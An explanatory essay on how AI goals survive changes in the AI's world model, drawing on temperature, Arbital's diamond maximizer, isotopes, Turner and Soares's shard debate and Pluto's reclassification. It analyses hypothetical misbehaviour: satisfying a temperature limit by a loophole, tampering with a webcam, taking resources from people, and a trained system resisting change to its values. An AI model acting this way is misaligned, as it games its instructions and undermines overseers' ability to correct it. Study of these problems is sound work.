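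The coin also shows how the two conditions can conflict. The bias mediates between the batches, but its later decimal places can't be determined from either one. The majority side is easy to read from either batch, but it does not make them independent. Like the bias, temperature mediates, but its last few digits can't be determined from either chunk of gas. This matters less for a goal than for a theory, because the proof above never used mediation by the *old* variable. Whether the gas is below 300 K can be determined from either chunk, except within a few millionths of a degree of that limit. If the new model explains the connection between the chunks, it must contain the answer.

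Redundancy also has a weaker version. The discussion under a 2025 post, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, gives the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects both whether the mirror is foggy and whether a person has goose pimples. Once someone has looked at the mirror, the goose pimples tell them almost nothing more about the temperature, and vice versa. But both signs reveal only a cruder fact, roughly whether the room is above or below the temperature at which the mirror fogs. According to the post, whenever a variable of this weaker kind exists, a cruder one exists that each part nearly determines. The post's original proof had an invalid step, and a new proof followed in August 2026. The cruder variable may not be enough for a goal. An instruction to keep the bathroom within half a degree of 20 °C depends on distinctions that neither sign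 reveals, so these two signs would not guarantee its translation.

### When the new theory makes different predictions

The theorem assumes that both models give exactly the same probabilities for $X_1$ and $X_2$. Scientific revolutions usually change predictions, and physicists abandoned caloric because its predictions about friction were wrong. The theorem therefore at first seems to apply to little of the history of science.

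The assumption is less restrictive than it looks because it covers only the two observables in question, and the models may disagree about everything else. For example, caloric and kinetic theorists disagreed about paddle wheels but agreed about two chunks of gas at rest in a sealed vessel. The first half of the theorem doesn't even require full agreement about those two observables. The proof above used only the prediction that $f_1(X_1)$ always equals $f_2(X_2)$, so the new theory may change how likely each temperature is, as long as it still implies that the chunks have the same temperature.

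Even that prediction can change. General relativity implies that a column of gas in equilibrium is slightly warmer at the bottom, by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ degrees for each metre of height on Earth. No thermometer could detect this in a laboratory, but near a neutron star the difference would be large, and "the temperature of the gas" would need a rule for which height to use. Rivat would judge what a term refers to only within the range where the old theory is accurate, and the same restriction suits the theorem. If the observables come from that range, the theorem's guarantee is sound within it and does not extend beyond it.

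Wentworth and Lorell hope scientists could use the conditions to check whether a concept is likely to fit theories that nobody has thought of yet. This would partly meet Stanford's demand for a test that works before a scientific revolution. But the scientist would have to assume that the future theory divides the world into the same two parts and explains the connection between them. The theorem also shows that a translation exists but gives no method for finding it in a large model. The 2026 post *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* discusses another theory, condensation, which addresses the similar question of when two agents will and won't use the same latent variables.

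So the theorem gives a plausible account of why temperature survived, in which the agreement between instruments plays the part of redundancy. Different thermometers, or the same thermometer in different parts of a bath, each revealed the same fact, and any theory that explained their agreement had to contain that fact in some form. It is a reconstruction, since nobody in the nineteenth century checked these conditions. (Wentworth and Lorell were also trying to explain why different neural networks seem to form similar concepts.)

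### The amount of caloric in a body

A supporter of caloric could have said that "the amount of caloric in this body" was redundant too. One way to find it was to record all the caloric that had flowed in and out. Another was to examine the body's present state, using a thermometer and tables of how much heat each substance absorbs. If caloric is conserved, the two methods must give the same figure for how much the body has gained.

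The amount of caloric in a body of water can be worked out from a record of what has entered and left, or from the water's present state. The two methods agree when people simply mix hot and cold water, as in many early experiments on heat, but they disagree when Joule stirs the water with paddles. If he stirs a kilogram of water until it is one degree warmer and then lets it cool to its starting temperature, it gives off about 4,200 joules of heat. According to the record, the water has lost caloric and taken none in, but its present state implies that the amount is unchanged. The gap grows each time he repeats this. No single quantity fits both methods, so redundancy fails and the theorem guarantees nothing. Rumford's results of 1798 had already given reason to expect this, about fifty years before most physicists gave up the caloric theory.

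Physicists dropped the word "caloric", but they may have kept more of the idea than that suggests. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, argues that dropping a term can hide continuity between theories, just as keeping one can hide a radical change, and asks what people might say now if physicists had kept "caloric". The two obvious candidates for what the word would now mean are energy and entropy. Rudolf Clausius, who introduced entropy, defined a change in it as the heat that flows in divided by the temperature. A perfect engine passes on exactly as much entropy as it receives, as Carnot thought it did with caloric, but friction creates more entropy.

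| What happens to the body | Caloric, in the old theory | Energy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat flows in | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Someone slowly compresses an insulated gas | No change | Rises | No change |
| An insulated gas expands into an empty vessel | No change | No change | Rises |
| Someone stirs an insulated liquid | No change | Rises | Rises |

Neither candidate matches caloric in every row. Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, gives another reason not to treat "caloric" as an early name for one of them. Psillos argued that caloric theory's successes did not depend on its claims about a material fluid. Chang replies that the historical record shows that beliefs about the fluid's properties were central to those successes.

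The right translation of a goal also depends on its purpose. "Let no caloric into the cold store" translates easily as "let no heat through the walls", and an engineer testing insulation would accept this. Someone storing food would not, because a powerful fan inside the store could warm the food without any heat crossing the walls. That person wanted a low temperature, so the original goal should have specified one.

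### "Keep this sample below 300 K"

For a box of vaccine, a refrigeration system can follow this instruction in the same way under the caloric, kinetic and statistical theories. The instruction fails for a kind of sample that physicists first produced in 1951.

The nuclei in some crystals behave like tiny magnets, known as *spins*. In a magnetic field, a spin has less energy when it points along the field than when it points against it. The spins exchange energy with one another much faster than with the rest of the crystal, so for a while they can have a temperature of their own. Suppose there are $N$ spins, $n$ of them point against the field, and each of those has extra energy $\varepsilon$. Counting the possible arrangements gives the entropy, and the statistical definition of temperature then gives

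$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{dS}{dE} = \frac{k}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{N-n}{n}$$

While fewer than half the spins point against the field, adding energy increases the number of possible arrangements, so the temperature is positive. Beyond the halfway point, adding energy reduces the number of arrangements, and therefore the entropy, which makes the temperature negative. The table uses an energy gap that gives round temperatures. Real nuclear spins have a far smaller gap, which keeps the shares much closer to half.

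| Spins against the field | $1/T$, per kelvin | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0.0100 | 100 K |
| 42% | 0.0033 | 300 K |
| 50% | 0 | Infinite |
| 58% | −0.0033 | −300 K |
| 73% | −0.0100 | −100 K |

The energy rises steadily down the table. Edward Purcell and Robert Pound reached the lower half by reversing the magnetic field on a lithium fluoride crystal too quickly for the spins to follow. The spins went from room temperature to about −350 K, then returned over several minutes, passing through infinite temperature.

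A body at −100 K is hotter than any body at a positive temperature. If a small amount of energy $q$ passes from body A to body B, the total entropy changes by

$$q\left(\frac{1}{T_B} - \frac{1}{T_A}\right)$$

and heat flows spontaneously in the direction that makes this positive. With A at −100 K and B at 300 K, the bracket is 0.0033 + 0.0100, so heat flows from A to B. The result is the same for any positive $T_B$, however high.

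The number −100 is still less than 300, so the spins satisfy the instruction. A system looking for the easiest way to obey it might reverse a magnetic field instead of running a refrigerator. Norsen argues that physicists who speak of negative temperatures mean exactly what people meant by "temperature" in the seventeenth century. That is defensible as a claim about what the word refers to, but the people who set the limit wanted the sample cold and assumed that a lower number always meant colder.

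Writing the limit in terms of inverse temperature removes the problem. For every positive temperature, "$T$ is below 300" is equivalent to

$$\frac{1}{T} > \frac{1}{300}$$

At −100 K the left side is −0.0100, so the spins correctly fail the test. The test works because heat always flows towards the body with the higher $1/T$. Inverse temperature therefore orders bodies from hot to cold across the whole table, whereas temperature itself jumps from plus infinity to minus infinity in the middle.

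A designer could not have foreseen this from the theorem about natural latents. Temperature and inverse temperature each determine the other, so they count as the same natural latent. Limits written in either one allow the same states within the range people had tested, and differ only in states to which a nineteenth-century model gave almost no probability. The theorem's error terms give such states almost no weight. Some physicists also prefer a definition of entropy that counts every state up to a given energy. Under that definition, the reversed spins have an enormous positive temperature, and the original wording of the limit would have excluded them.

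A designer in 1880 could have avoided depending on the choice of temperature scale by requiring that heat would flow from a large bath at 300 K into the sample if the two touched. This specifies temperature by its causal role. A sample with reversed spins would not meet this goal because it would warm the bath.

The comparison needs care when parts of the sample are at different temperatures. Just after Purcell and Pound reversed the field, the spins were at −350 K while the rest of the crystal was still near room temperature. A thermometer that responds to the motion of atoms would have shown almost nothing unusual, because the spins held little energy. Measuring the two parts would not give a common temperature, so "the temperature of the sample" is no longer redundant. The designer can require every part that stores heat to pass the test separately, but the system can apply that rule only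 to the parts it knows about.

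## Diamonds, carbon and isotopes

AI researchers use diamond as a test case for goals because anybody can point at a diamond and chemists can say exactly how its atoms fit together. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an article on a website about AI alignment, describes an AI with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody wants such an AI, but the example lets researchers study whether designers could make an AI pursue even one simple thing, without first having to say what people value.

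The article's measure counts carbon atoms that share electrons with exactly four other carbon atoms. (In graphite, each atom has only three such neighbours.) A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons "and any number of neutrons". Each atom's score is the time it spends bonded this way, measured by a clock that travels with it. Specifying the clock in advance avoids the kind of ambiguity that relativity created for mass. If a diamond moves at 0.6 of the speed of light for ten years of Earth time, every observer agrees that each of its atoms has a score of eight years.

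The definition still covers at least one thing that isn't diamond. A molecule of neopentane, a gas at room temperature, has five carbon atoms, and the central one is bonded to the other four. The AI would still make diamond rather than neopentane, because only a fifth of neopentane's carbon atoms fit the definition, while nearly every atom in a diamond does. By Arbital's standard, a definition is acceptable if the thing that scores highest on it is something people would recognise as diamond.

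### An AI that can imagine only atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two ways for the goal to fail. The designers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, so they may define diamond in terms of things that do not exist. Or they may define diamond correctly but be unable to find it in the AI's model.

AIXI has the second problem, because its models can be any computer programs that predict its inputs. Designers know what such a program's output means, since it predicts the stream of bits from the AI's webcam. They have no general way to tell which part of the program, if any, stands for a diamond. The best predictor might even simulate a universe in which an intelligent civilisation evolves and works out what the webcam will show next. (A goal of seeing pictures of diamonds would be easy to write, but the AI could achieve it by tampering with the webcam,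 which is de Blanc's objection to goals over percepts.)

The designers could instead allow only models that they know how to read. Arbital imagines designers who know about atoms but not about nuclei, and who build the AI like this:

1. Every universe that the AI can imagine consists of indivisible atoms. Its model represents a carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it.
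2. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.
3. The AI runs on an indestructible computer inside the universe, and a fixed rule turns the light that reaches its webcam into input. This sets aside the separate problem of how an AI finds itself in its own model.
4. The designers adjust the laws of their atomic physics until these fit everything anyone has observed so far. (Without adjustment, classical physics wrongly predicts that a hot object gives off unlimited energy as ultraviolet light.)

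The AI then sees the results of quantum experiments. A human physicist would conclude that atoms have parts, but the AI can't, because no universe it can represent contains a nucleus. It has to find the simplest universe of indivisible atoms that would produce the same results. That universe contains an enormous computer, built of indivisible atoms, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam.

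According to this model, a diamond in front of the webcam is only data in the enormous computer, so it adds nothing to the AI's score. The AI will try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, but no such universe exists. Arbital says it isn't obvious what the AI would do. It probably wouldn't stay idle, because more energy and knowledge might improve its chances of affecting the outer universe, and it could take both from people.

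An AI with a wider imagination would do no better if its designers had still written the utility function over indivisible atoms. Let $A$ be the set of atomic universes and $Q$ the set of all the others, and suppose that every universe in $Q$ has the same utility $c$. The expected score of an action $a$ is then

$$\sum_{w \in A} P(w)\,U(w,a) \;+\; c\,P(Q)$$

The second term is the same for every action, so it never affects a choice. An AI that is 99.9999% sure it lives in $Q$ would still choose its actions entirely for their effects in $A$. It would give up a tonne of diamond in $Q$ for a one-in-a-billion chance of one more diamond atom in $A$.

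### Never having a crisis

One could argue that the atomic AI never has an ontological crisis. Its utility function covers every universe it can represent, so its goal never becomes undefined. De Blanc's agent has trouble because it moves from one ontology to another, whereas the atomic AI only rearranges the contents of its original one.

The goal still ranks outcomes, but no longer in a way its designers would accept, so it has not carried over. An undefined goal might at least produce an error that somebody notices. But the atomic AI still predicts its webcam input accurately and computes a score for each action, and nothing in its calculations shows that the score no longer tracks diamonds.

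If the designers restrict the AI to models they can read, they may exclude the true physics. They could instead allow every possible model, which would include the true one, but they couldn't identify diamonds in it. Designers today could define the goal in terms of quantum fields, but physicists have used quantum fields for only about a century and may yet find something more fundamental.

One commonsense solution is for the AI to do what people did when physicists discovered nuclei. People who wanted diamonds still wanted them, and decided that a carbon atom was really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding*, and reported no known formula that would make an AI take it. De Blanc's search is arguably such a formula, but only for very small models whose states someone has already listed. The step was also less automatic than it looks,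 because chemists took years to settle on six protons as what makes an atom carbon.

### How "element" came to mean atomic number

Nineteenth-century chemists thought that all the atoms of an element were identical, and they identified each element by its chemical behaviour and atomic weight. Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the periodic table mainly by weight. Around 1913, Frederick Soddy found that some products of radioactive decay had different weights but no chemical process could separate them, so the two criteria could classify the same atoms differently. Soddy wrote that ten places in the periodic table contained over forty distinct elements. He later named atoms that share a place *isotopes*.

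One of these products, Radium G, behaved exactly like lead, but its calculated weight was 206.0, while the official figure for lead was 207.1. Schloeder's *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?* quotes Soddy's prediction that such products "should be 'lead'". Soddy's colleague Alexander Russell thought that Radium G was a different element that nobody could separate from lead. Soddy himself described it both ways in the same year.

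Also in 1913, Henry Moseley fired electrons at samples of metal and measured the X-rays that came out. The strongest X-rays from each metal had a frequency close to

$$\nu = 2.47 \times 10^{15}\,(N-1)^2 \text{ per second}$$

where $N$ is a whole number that goes up by one from each element to the next. Moseley concluded that $N$ was the positive charge of the nucleus. This *atomic number* also removed an anomaly. Cobalt atoms are slightly heavier than nickel atoms on average, so a table arranged strictly by weight would put them the wrong way round. Their X-rays gave 27 for cobalt and 28 for nickel, which matches their chemistry.

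In 1923 the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry proposed to redefine "element" to take account of isotopes. *Elements, Compounds, and Other Chemical Kinds* (Hendry, 2006) describes the long debate around this decision. Friedrich Paneth had argued since 1916 that nuclear charge should define an element, because isotopes undergo the same reactions. Some chemists thought that nuclear charge was a matter for physicists. In the 1930s, after the discovery of heavy hydrogen, Ida Noddack pointed out that an electric current can separate the isotopes of hydrogen, so they are not chemically identical. She proposed a system of about 260 elements, one for each isotope.

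Noddack's system would have kept weight as the criterion but lost Mendeleev's table. The official weight of chlorine, about 35.5, is an average of about 76% chlorine-35 and 24% chlorine-37, and no chlorine atom has that weight. Hendry remarks that chemists could preserve Mendeleev's table only by changing the property that defined each place in it.

### Specifying diamond by a sample

A designer who couldn't predict any of this might show the AI a diamond instead of describing one, and tell it to make more of the same kind of stuff. According to the causal theory of reference, people named gold and water this way. In Saul Kripke's version, a little fool's gold among the samples didn't change what "gold" meant. If the rest of the samples had atomic number 79, the word meant the element with that atomic number, even though nobody had heard of atomic numbers.

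Schloeder then describes the main difficulty, which philosophers call the *qua problem*, from the Latin for "as". Any sample belongs to many kinds. The diamond on the table is also a crystal, a gemstone, a piece of carbon and a thing that scratches glass, so pointing at it doesn't show which kind the designer means.

Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher proposed a reply to the qua problem. Speakers use a set of samples, a set of *foils*, which are things the word should not cover, and a list of properties that every sample has and each foil lacks at least one of. The word then refers to whatever has the inner constitution that helps cause those properties in every sample and that no foil has. For diamond, the properties could include being hard and transparent, and the foils could include graphite, glass and sapphire. Graphite is an important foil because it also consists of carbon. Without it,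 the AI could take "the same kind of stuff" to mean carbon in any form and deliver soot instead of diamond.

Others think facts about the world can settle this without a list. Jaakko Reinikainen, whose view Schloeder also discusses, holds that one property of a sample often explains most of the others and why they occur together. In a diamond, this is presumably the arrangement of the carbon atoms. Hendry (2023) similarly holds that structure makes a chemical substance what it is. But Iikawa and Sasaki object that naming a kind in this way would require each thing to fit into a single hierarchy of kinds, and scientists use kinds that cut across such hierarchies. For example, "Newtonian fluid", a fluid whose viscosity doesn't depend on how fast it flows, belongs to both physics and chemistry.

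What counts as the same stuff can also depend on the theory in use. McDowell, in *Externalism without Essentialism*, contrasts Kripke with Hilary Putnam, who said that two liquids are the same if they share their important properties, and that people's interests determine which properties those are. McDowell thinks this leaves several relations of sameness. Water and ice are different substances in a theory of fluid flow but the same substance in elementary chemistry, and the physics of quarks and electrons may not pick out water at all.

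McDowell also notes a problem with using inner structure as the test. Chemists care about composition because it explains so much of what a substance does. If they found Putnam's Twin Earth liquid, which differs from water only in composition, their theory would be badly wrong, and they would lose their reason for thinking that composition decides what water is. An instruction to make things with the same inner structure as a sample should therefore work well if a revision adds detail to present-day chemistry, but less reliably if the revision overthrows that chemistry, which is when an AI would most need the instruction.

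Even when the theory is sound, a substance's structure may be hard to state. In a glass of pure water, some H₂O molecules are always splitting into charged fragments and others are joined in clusters, so the water is not simply a collection of H₂O molecules. Hendry (2006) proposes that water is whatever forms when H₂O molecules come together and interact spontaneously. He notes that the nuclei in one such molecule could, in theory, fuse into a neon atom, which would then count as water, so he adds that the hydrogen and oxygen must survive. An AI told to maximise water would have searched for gaps like this in the definition.

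Carvers in China worked for thousands of years with one kind of jade, a tough stone now called nephrite. From the eighteenth century they also used large amounts of jadeite from Burma, and in 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the two are different minerals. Both still count as jade. Hendry thinks this only shows that "jade" isn't the name of a chemical substance, and expects that any chemist talking to other chemists would say which mineral they meant. If an AI is shown a jade bowl and told to fetch more of the same stone, it should accept either mineral if the customer wants to make bowls, but only the mineral the bowl is made of if the customer is studying crystals.

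### Whether chemists made a discovery or a decision

When chemists concluded that Radium G was lead, they may have discovered what "lead" had always meant, or they may have chosen a new meaning for it. In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, LaPorte holds that scientists choose in such cases. According to Levy's review of the book, LaPorte denies that scientists discover the truth of sentences such as "whales are not fish".

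Hendry retells LaPorte's thought experiment about water. Scientists who have never heard of isotopes travel to a planet whose rivers contain heavy water, in which the hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron. Fish from Earth soon die in it, and the travellers conclude that it isn't water. Meanwhile, chemists on Earth discover isotopes and decide that heavy hydrogen is hydrogen and that heavy water is water. LaPorte thinks neither group has made a mistake, because the old use of "water" didn't settle whether heavy water counts as water.

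Schloeder agrees and gives an argument from the behaviour of chemists. If there had already been a fact about whether Radium G was lead, they should have tried to discover it. Schloeder finds no sign in their publications that anyone did. They used both ways of speaking for about ten years and then kept the more convenient one. Schloeder concludes that the old meaning left the question open, and that the causal theory is therefore wrong about such words. (LaPorte thinks the causal theory survives.)

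This account of the record seems too strong, because Paneth was arguing about what defines an element during those ten years, and Noddack later argued for the opposite answer. But Schloeder could reply that they were arguing about which definition would serve chemistry best. Neither seems to have argued from what earlier chemists had meant.

Hendry argues that "hydrogen" already referred to nuclear charge in the 1780s, and that chemists discovered this in the twentieth century. Antoine Lavoisier used the names of elements for things that are components of other substances, survive chemical change, and explain how their compounds behave. When he prepared hydrogen, his methods collected atoms with one unit of nuclear charge, whatever they weighed. Both charge and weight survive chemical change, but charge explains nearly all of an element's chemical behaviour. Chlorine-37, for example, reacts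 only about 1% more slowly than chlorine-35. Heavy water does slow some processes in living things by a factor of six or seven, because an added neutron doubles the weight of the hydrogen nucleus, but no other element shows such large effects.

The argument is more persuasive about how Lavoisier used the names in his explanations than about how he defined them. Best (2015), in *Meta-Incommensurability between Theories of Meaning*, quotes Lavoisier's statement that the substances "we have not yet been able to decompose are for us elements". By that rule, somebody who separated chlorine into two gases of different weights would arguably have shown that chlorine was not an element. Hendry replies that Lavoisier applied the rule inconsistently, since he left soda and potash off his list of elements although nobody had yet decomposed them. This is a fair reason to give the rule less weight, but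 Lavoisier still had two ideas of an element. The discovery of isotopes showed that they conflict, much as relativity showed that Newton's two beliefs about mass do.

Hendry also limits the conclusion to people with chemists' interests. Jewellers and miners used "gold" and "diamond" long before anyone had a theory of elements, and LaPorte may well be right about their words.

### Whether carbon-14 counts

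Nearly 99% of natural carbon is carbon-12, which has six protons and six neutrons. About 1% is carbon-13, which has one more neutron. Carbon-14, with eight neutrons, is radioactive, and half of any sample decays into nitrogen in about 5,730 years. If an AI's first model of the world contains indivisible carbon atoms of weight 12, and the AI then learns about nuclei, it has at least three ways to rebind its goal to the new model.

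| What "carbon" now means | Carbon-12 | Carbon-13 | Carbon-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An atom of weight 12 | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Any type of nucleus found in the sample diamond | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Any nucleus with six protons | Counts | Counts | Counts |

The first reading would change what the AI does. In an ordinary diamond, each carbon-13 atom would not count, and neither would its four neighbours. The AI would therefore value the diamond about 5% less, and it would put effort into removing carbon-13 atoms that a jeweller could not detect.

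The second and third readings differ because of the age of diamonds. A mined diamond contains carbon-13, so the sample shows that a slightly different atomic weight doesn't matter. But most mined diamonds are over a billion years old, and any carbon-14 they once contained has decayed, so the sample doesn't show whether carbon-14 is acceptable.

Hendry holds that chemists' word "carbon" covered carbon-14 before anyone had found it, so the AI only has to discover that carbon-14 is carbon. On LaPorte's view, the word's earlier use may leave that question open, in which case an AI that gave an answer would be making a decision on someone else's behalf. Arbital's definition avoids the dispute by specifying "any number of neutrons", but only someone who already knows about neutrons can write such a definition.

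Even if Hendry is right about the word, people may not want what it refers to. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked what we would say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. A diamond made of carbon-14 is very close to Waismann's example. One carat of it would undergo about 33 billion radioactive decays a second. A jeweller would refuse it, but an engineer building a long-lasting battery might want only that kind, because the decays can supply electricity.

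The effect on the AI's behaviour also depends on the period over which the AI counts diamond. A carbon-14 nucleus lasts about 8,270 years on average. In a diamond made entirely of carbon-14, an atom stops counting when it or any of its four neighbours decays, so it counts for an average of a fifth of that time, or about 1,650 years. An AI that adds up diamond over the whole future would avoid building with carbon-14 even if the definition allowed it. If the goal were the amount of diamond at the end of one year, the loss would be only 0.06%, and the AI would use whatever carbon was nearest.

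Arbital compares the question about carbon-14 with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once they learn that minds have parts, they have to decide how to value a creature that has some of the parts, such as empathy and planning, but not the full use of language. They would still have to decide this even if they knew everything about the chimpanzee's brain. Settling such cases by convention does little harm for diamond, but which convention to use for "person" is itself a serious moral question.

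This puts a limit on any automatic procedure for rebinding. The online discussion *implications of automated ontology identification* considers a procedure that learns only from people's answers to factual questions, and asks where it would get information about values if it could also settle cases that depend on them. One participant suggests that the information comes from assuming there is a true boundary to be found. LaPorte and Hendry disagree about whether there is such a boundary for carbon-14.

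### Searching the model for a described structure

One proposal is to write a program that searches the AI's model for anything with the structure of diamond, and to rerun it whenever the model changes. The designers wouldn't need to know in advance how the model will label diamonds, but they would need a modelling language in which the simplest accurate models represent ordinary things recognisably. Arbital leaves designing such a language as an open problem.

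Arbital suggests searching for things made of six X's, six Y's and six Z's, each bound by shared X's to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The X's are evidently electrons, and the Y's and Z's are protons and neutrons. Taken literally, this description covers only carbon-12, although Arbital's definition of the diamond maximizer includes the other isotopes. It also fits an antimatter diamond, which has positrons in place of electrons and would destroy anything it touched. Both errors are easy to correct, but they show how hard it is to write a structural description that covers exactly what its author intends.

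The description also assumes that the model contains protons and neutrons. In a model that lists only quarks and electrons, a carbon-12 nucleus is a group of 36 quarks, so the search finds nothing unless the model groups the quarks into threes. A practical AI would probably use several levels at once, with wings for designing aircraft, atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear engineering. According to Arbital, there was no known theory of how to reason with probabilities across such levels. Arbital also predicts that an AI will switch to a more efficient representation of diamonds long before it discovers any new physics. The search would therefore have to cope with many small revisions before a large one.

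### Finding the cause of diamond pictures

The designers could instead show the AI many photographs of diamonds and tell it to make more of whatever caused the photographs. This needs no description of atoms, and it works in any model that represents causes. The qua problem returns, however, because every photograph has other causes too, including the camera, the photographer and the lamp. Varying these would rule out most of them, just as Thomson ruled out the gas in his tube by changing it.

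Paul Christiano raised a more unusual objection, which applies to an AI advanced enough to reason about distant superintelligent beings. Suppose these beings predictably run a million simulations of the AI, each with the same camera input as the real one. The AI can't tell which of the million and one copies it is. If it treats them as equally likely, it should conclude that the simulators' software almost certainly causes its diamond pictures. The simulators can then control what the AI tries to make by choosing what that software contains.

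It is hard to say how seriously to take this. The problem can arise if the AI thinks the simulators are likely, whether or not they exist, but an AI could also reason in ways that give such possibilities little weight. A simpler version has already come up, when the atomic AI concluded that an enormous computer was producing its webcam pictures. If its goal had been to make more of whatever caused the pictures of diamonds, it would have tried to make more of something in that computer's memory.

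The search and the causal method could check each other, since a diamond should both have the right structure and be the cause of the pictures. If the two methods identify different things, or more than one thing, Arbital recommends asking the programmers rather than maximising an average over the candidates.

### Training an AI to want diamonds

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that designers might not need a definition of diamond. His plan starts with a large neural network that has learned to predict images and text, and so probably has a concept of diamond much like a person's. The network next learns to control a robot by imitating people. Designers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other things, such as a sapphire, five chairs, or a shiny white object that isn't a diamond. Turner hopes training will most easily produce this behaviour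 by making the network's decisions depend on the diamond concept it already has.

The network then gets harder tasks, such as solving mazes or winning chess games to reach a diamond, so it learns to plan while diamonds remain the thing all its rewards have in common. Turner expects it to acquire other motives too, such as a liking for games or for power, and calls each of these influences on its decisions a *shard*. Once the system is intelligent enough to understand its own training, it should protect its interest in diamonds, because a future version without that interest would make fewer of them. The aim is an AI that makes many diamonds, and Turner doesn't think anyone should start by trying to build a pure maximizer.

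Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, replied that rewards for approaching diamonds would produce a robot that steers towards diamonds without being very intelligent. Training on tasks that demand real thought would also reward other things, such as understanding the world or saving memory, and these could become goals in their own right. The system might also come to want things that merely accompanied diamonds in training, such as glitter or being near a diamond. Soares worries most about what happens when the system reflects on these motives and tries to make them consistent. In people, the strongest motive doesn't always prevail. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking opponents and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet stop after thinking it over.

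Turner accepted that unwanted goals were a real risk, but thought that fairly simple changes to the training might prevent them. He didn't mind the system having some other values. He argued that a system that chooses actions mainly by how many diamonds they produce would, when reflecting on its values, reject any plan to stop valuing diamonds. That follows if diamonds are already its main concern when it begins to reflect. Soares doubted that they would be, and neither had an experiment that could settle it. They also disagreed about the purpose of the exercise. Soares wanted to learn how to aim an AI at a chosen target reliably, and he would learn little about that from an AI that made some diamonds but used most of its resources for other things.

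Neither argument fully deals with a change of ontology. A system may be determined to keep valuing diamonds and still have to work out what counts as a diamond in its new model. Turner lists a version of this problem among the plan's open questions. A system that believes it is a robot might learn that it is a program spread across many servers, and it is unclear what "being near a diamond" would then mean to it.

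Turner expects the system to keep seeking typical diamonds without needing an exact boundary. This is plausible as long as typical diamonds are the easiest to make. But the training examples work like Stanford and Kitcher's samples and foils, with the diamonds as samples and the sapphire as a foil, and they leave the same gaps. A carbon-14 diamond would be in neither group. Designers today could add one to either group, but nobody could have done so before 1940, when Martin Kamen and Sam Ruben discovered carbon-14.

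## The redefinition of "planet" and goals that defer to human judgement

A designer who had never heard of carbon-14 could still have told an AI to ask chemists about any new kind of carbon it came across. A goal that defers to human judgement in this way can accommodate discoveries the designer did not foresee. It also depends on how the people consulted make their decisions, which can vary a good deal even for a single word. For example, astronomers have twice changed which objects count as planets, once because of a new theory and once by a vote.

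### Two changes in what counts as a planet

The word "planet" comes from the Greek for "wanderer". National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) explains that for most of history, planets were bright specks that moved differently from the stars. Ancient astronomers counted seven: the Sun, the Moon, Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. They left out the Earth because they thought it stood still.

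In 1543 Nicolaus Copernicus published a model in which Mercury, Venus, the Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn circle the Sun. Astronomers who accepted it came to use "planet" for bodies that orbit the Sun, so they removed the Sun from the list of planets and added the Earth. They were slower to remove the Moon, and Galileo still called the moons of Jupiter planets in 1610. Astronomers later added Uranus and Neptune, and Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto in 1930.

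By 2000 astronomers knew that Pluto was one of many icy bodies in the Kuiper Belt, a region beyond Neptune. In 2005 a team led by Mike Brown found Eris, which is slightly smaller than Pluto in diameter but about a quarter more massive. It was hard to see why Pluto should be a planet if Eris was not.

The International Astronomical Union (IAU), the body that names things in the sky, took up the question at its assembly in Prague. On 24 August 2006, the IAU (2006) announced, its members agreed that a planet is a celestial body that

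1. orbits the Sun,
2. has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and
3. has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Pluto fails the third test because it shares its region with the rest of the Kuiper Belt. The IAU put it in a new class of "dwarf planets", along with Eris and the large asteroid Ceres. The last column below uses a rival definition from the planetary scientist Alan Stern, in which a planet is anything massive enough to be round but not massive enough to shine as a star.

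| Body | Before Copernicus | In 1930 | IAU, 2006 | Stern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | Planet | Star | Star | Star |
| Moon | Planet | Satellite | Satellite | Planet |
| Earth | Not a planet | Planet | Planet | Planet |
| Mars | Planet | Planet | Planet | Planet |
| Pluto | Unknown | Planet | Dwarf planet | Planet |

### The vote and the objections to it

The definition passed by such a large majority that nobody counted the votes. Members then rejected a proposal to call the eight planets "classical planets", which would have allowed dwarf planets to count as another kind of planet. The resolution that made Pluto a dwarf planet passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions. A proposal to name Pluto's class "plutonian objects" failed by 183 votes to 186, so two switched votes would have reversed the result.

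More than 2,500 astronomers had attended the assembly. *Moons Are Planets* (2021) complains that hardly any planetary geoscientists took part, partly because few of them belong to the IAU or go to its meetings, and partly because the organisers had kept the proposal secret. Within five days, over 300 planetary scientists had signed a petition against the definition. Pearson (2026), in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn’t*, compares that number with the 411 people who voted on the Pluto resolution.

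Some objections concern the third test. One planetary scientist told National Geographic that not even the Earth or Jupiter has cleared its orbit, since asteroids travel along or near both orbits. Stern objects that the test depends on where a body is. A larger orbit is harder to clear, so the same body could count as a planet near the Sun but not further out. He told Pearson that the Earth would fail the test in the outer Solar System.

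*A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets* (2015) offers a version of the test that people can calculate. It asks whether a body has enough mass to clear its orbit during its star's lifetime, whether or not a few asteroids remain. For a body orbiting the Sun, the requirement is roughly

$$\frac{M}{M_{\text{Earth}}} \ge 0.0012\left(\frac{a}{a_{\text{Earth}}}\right)^{9/8}$$

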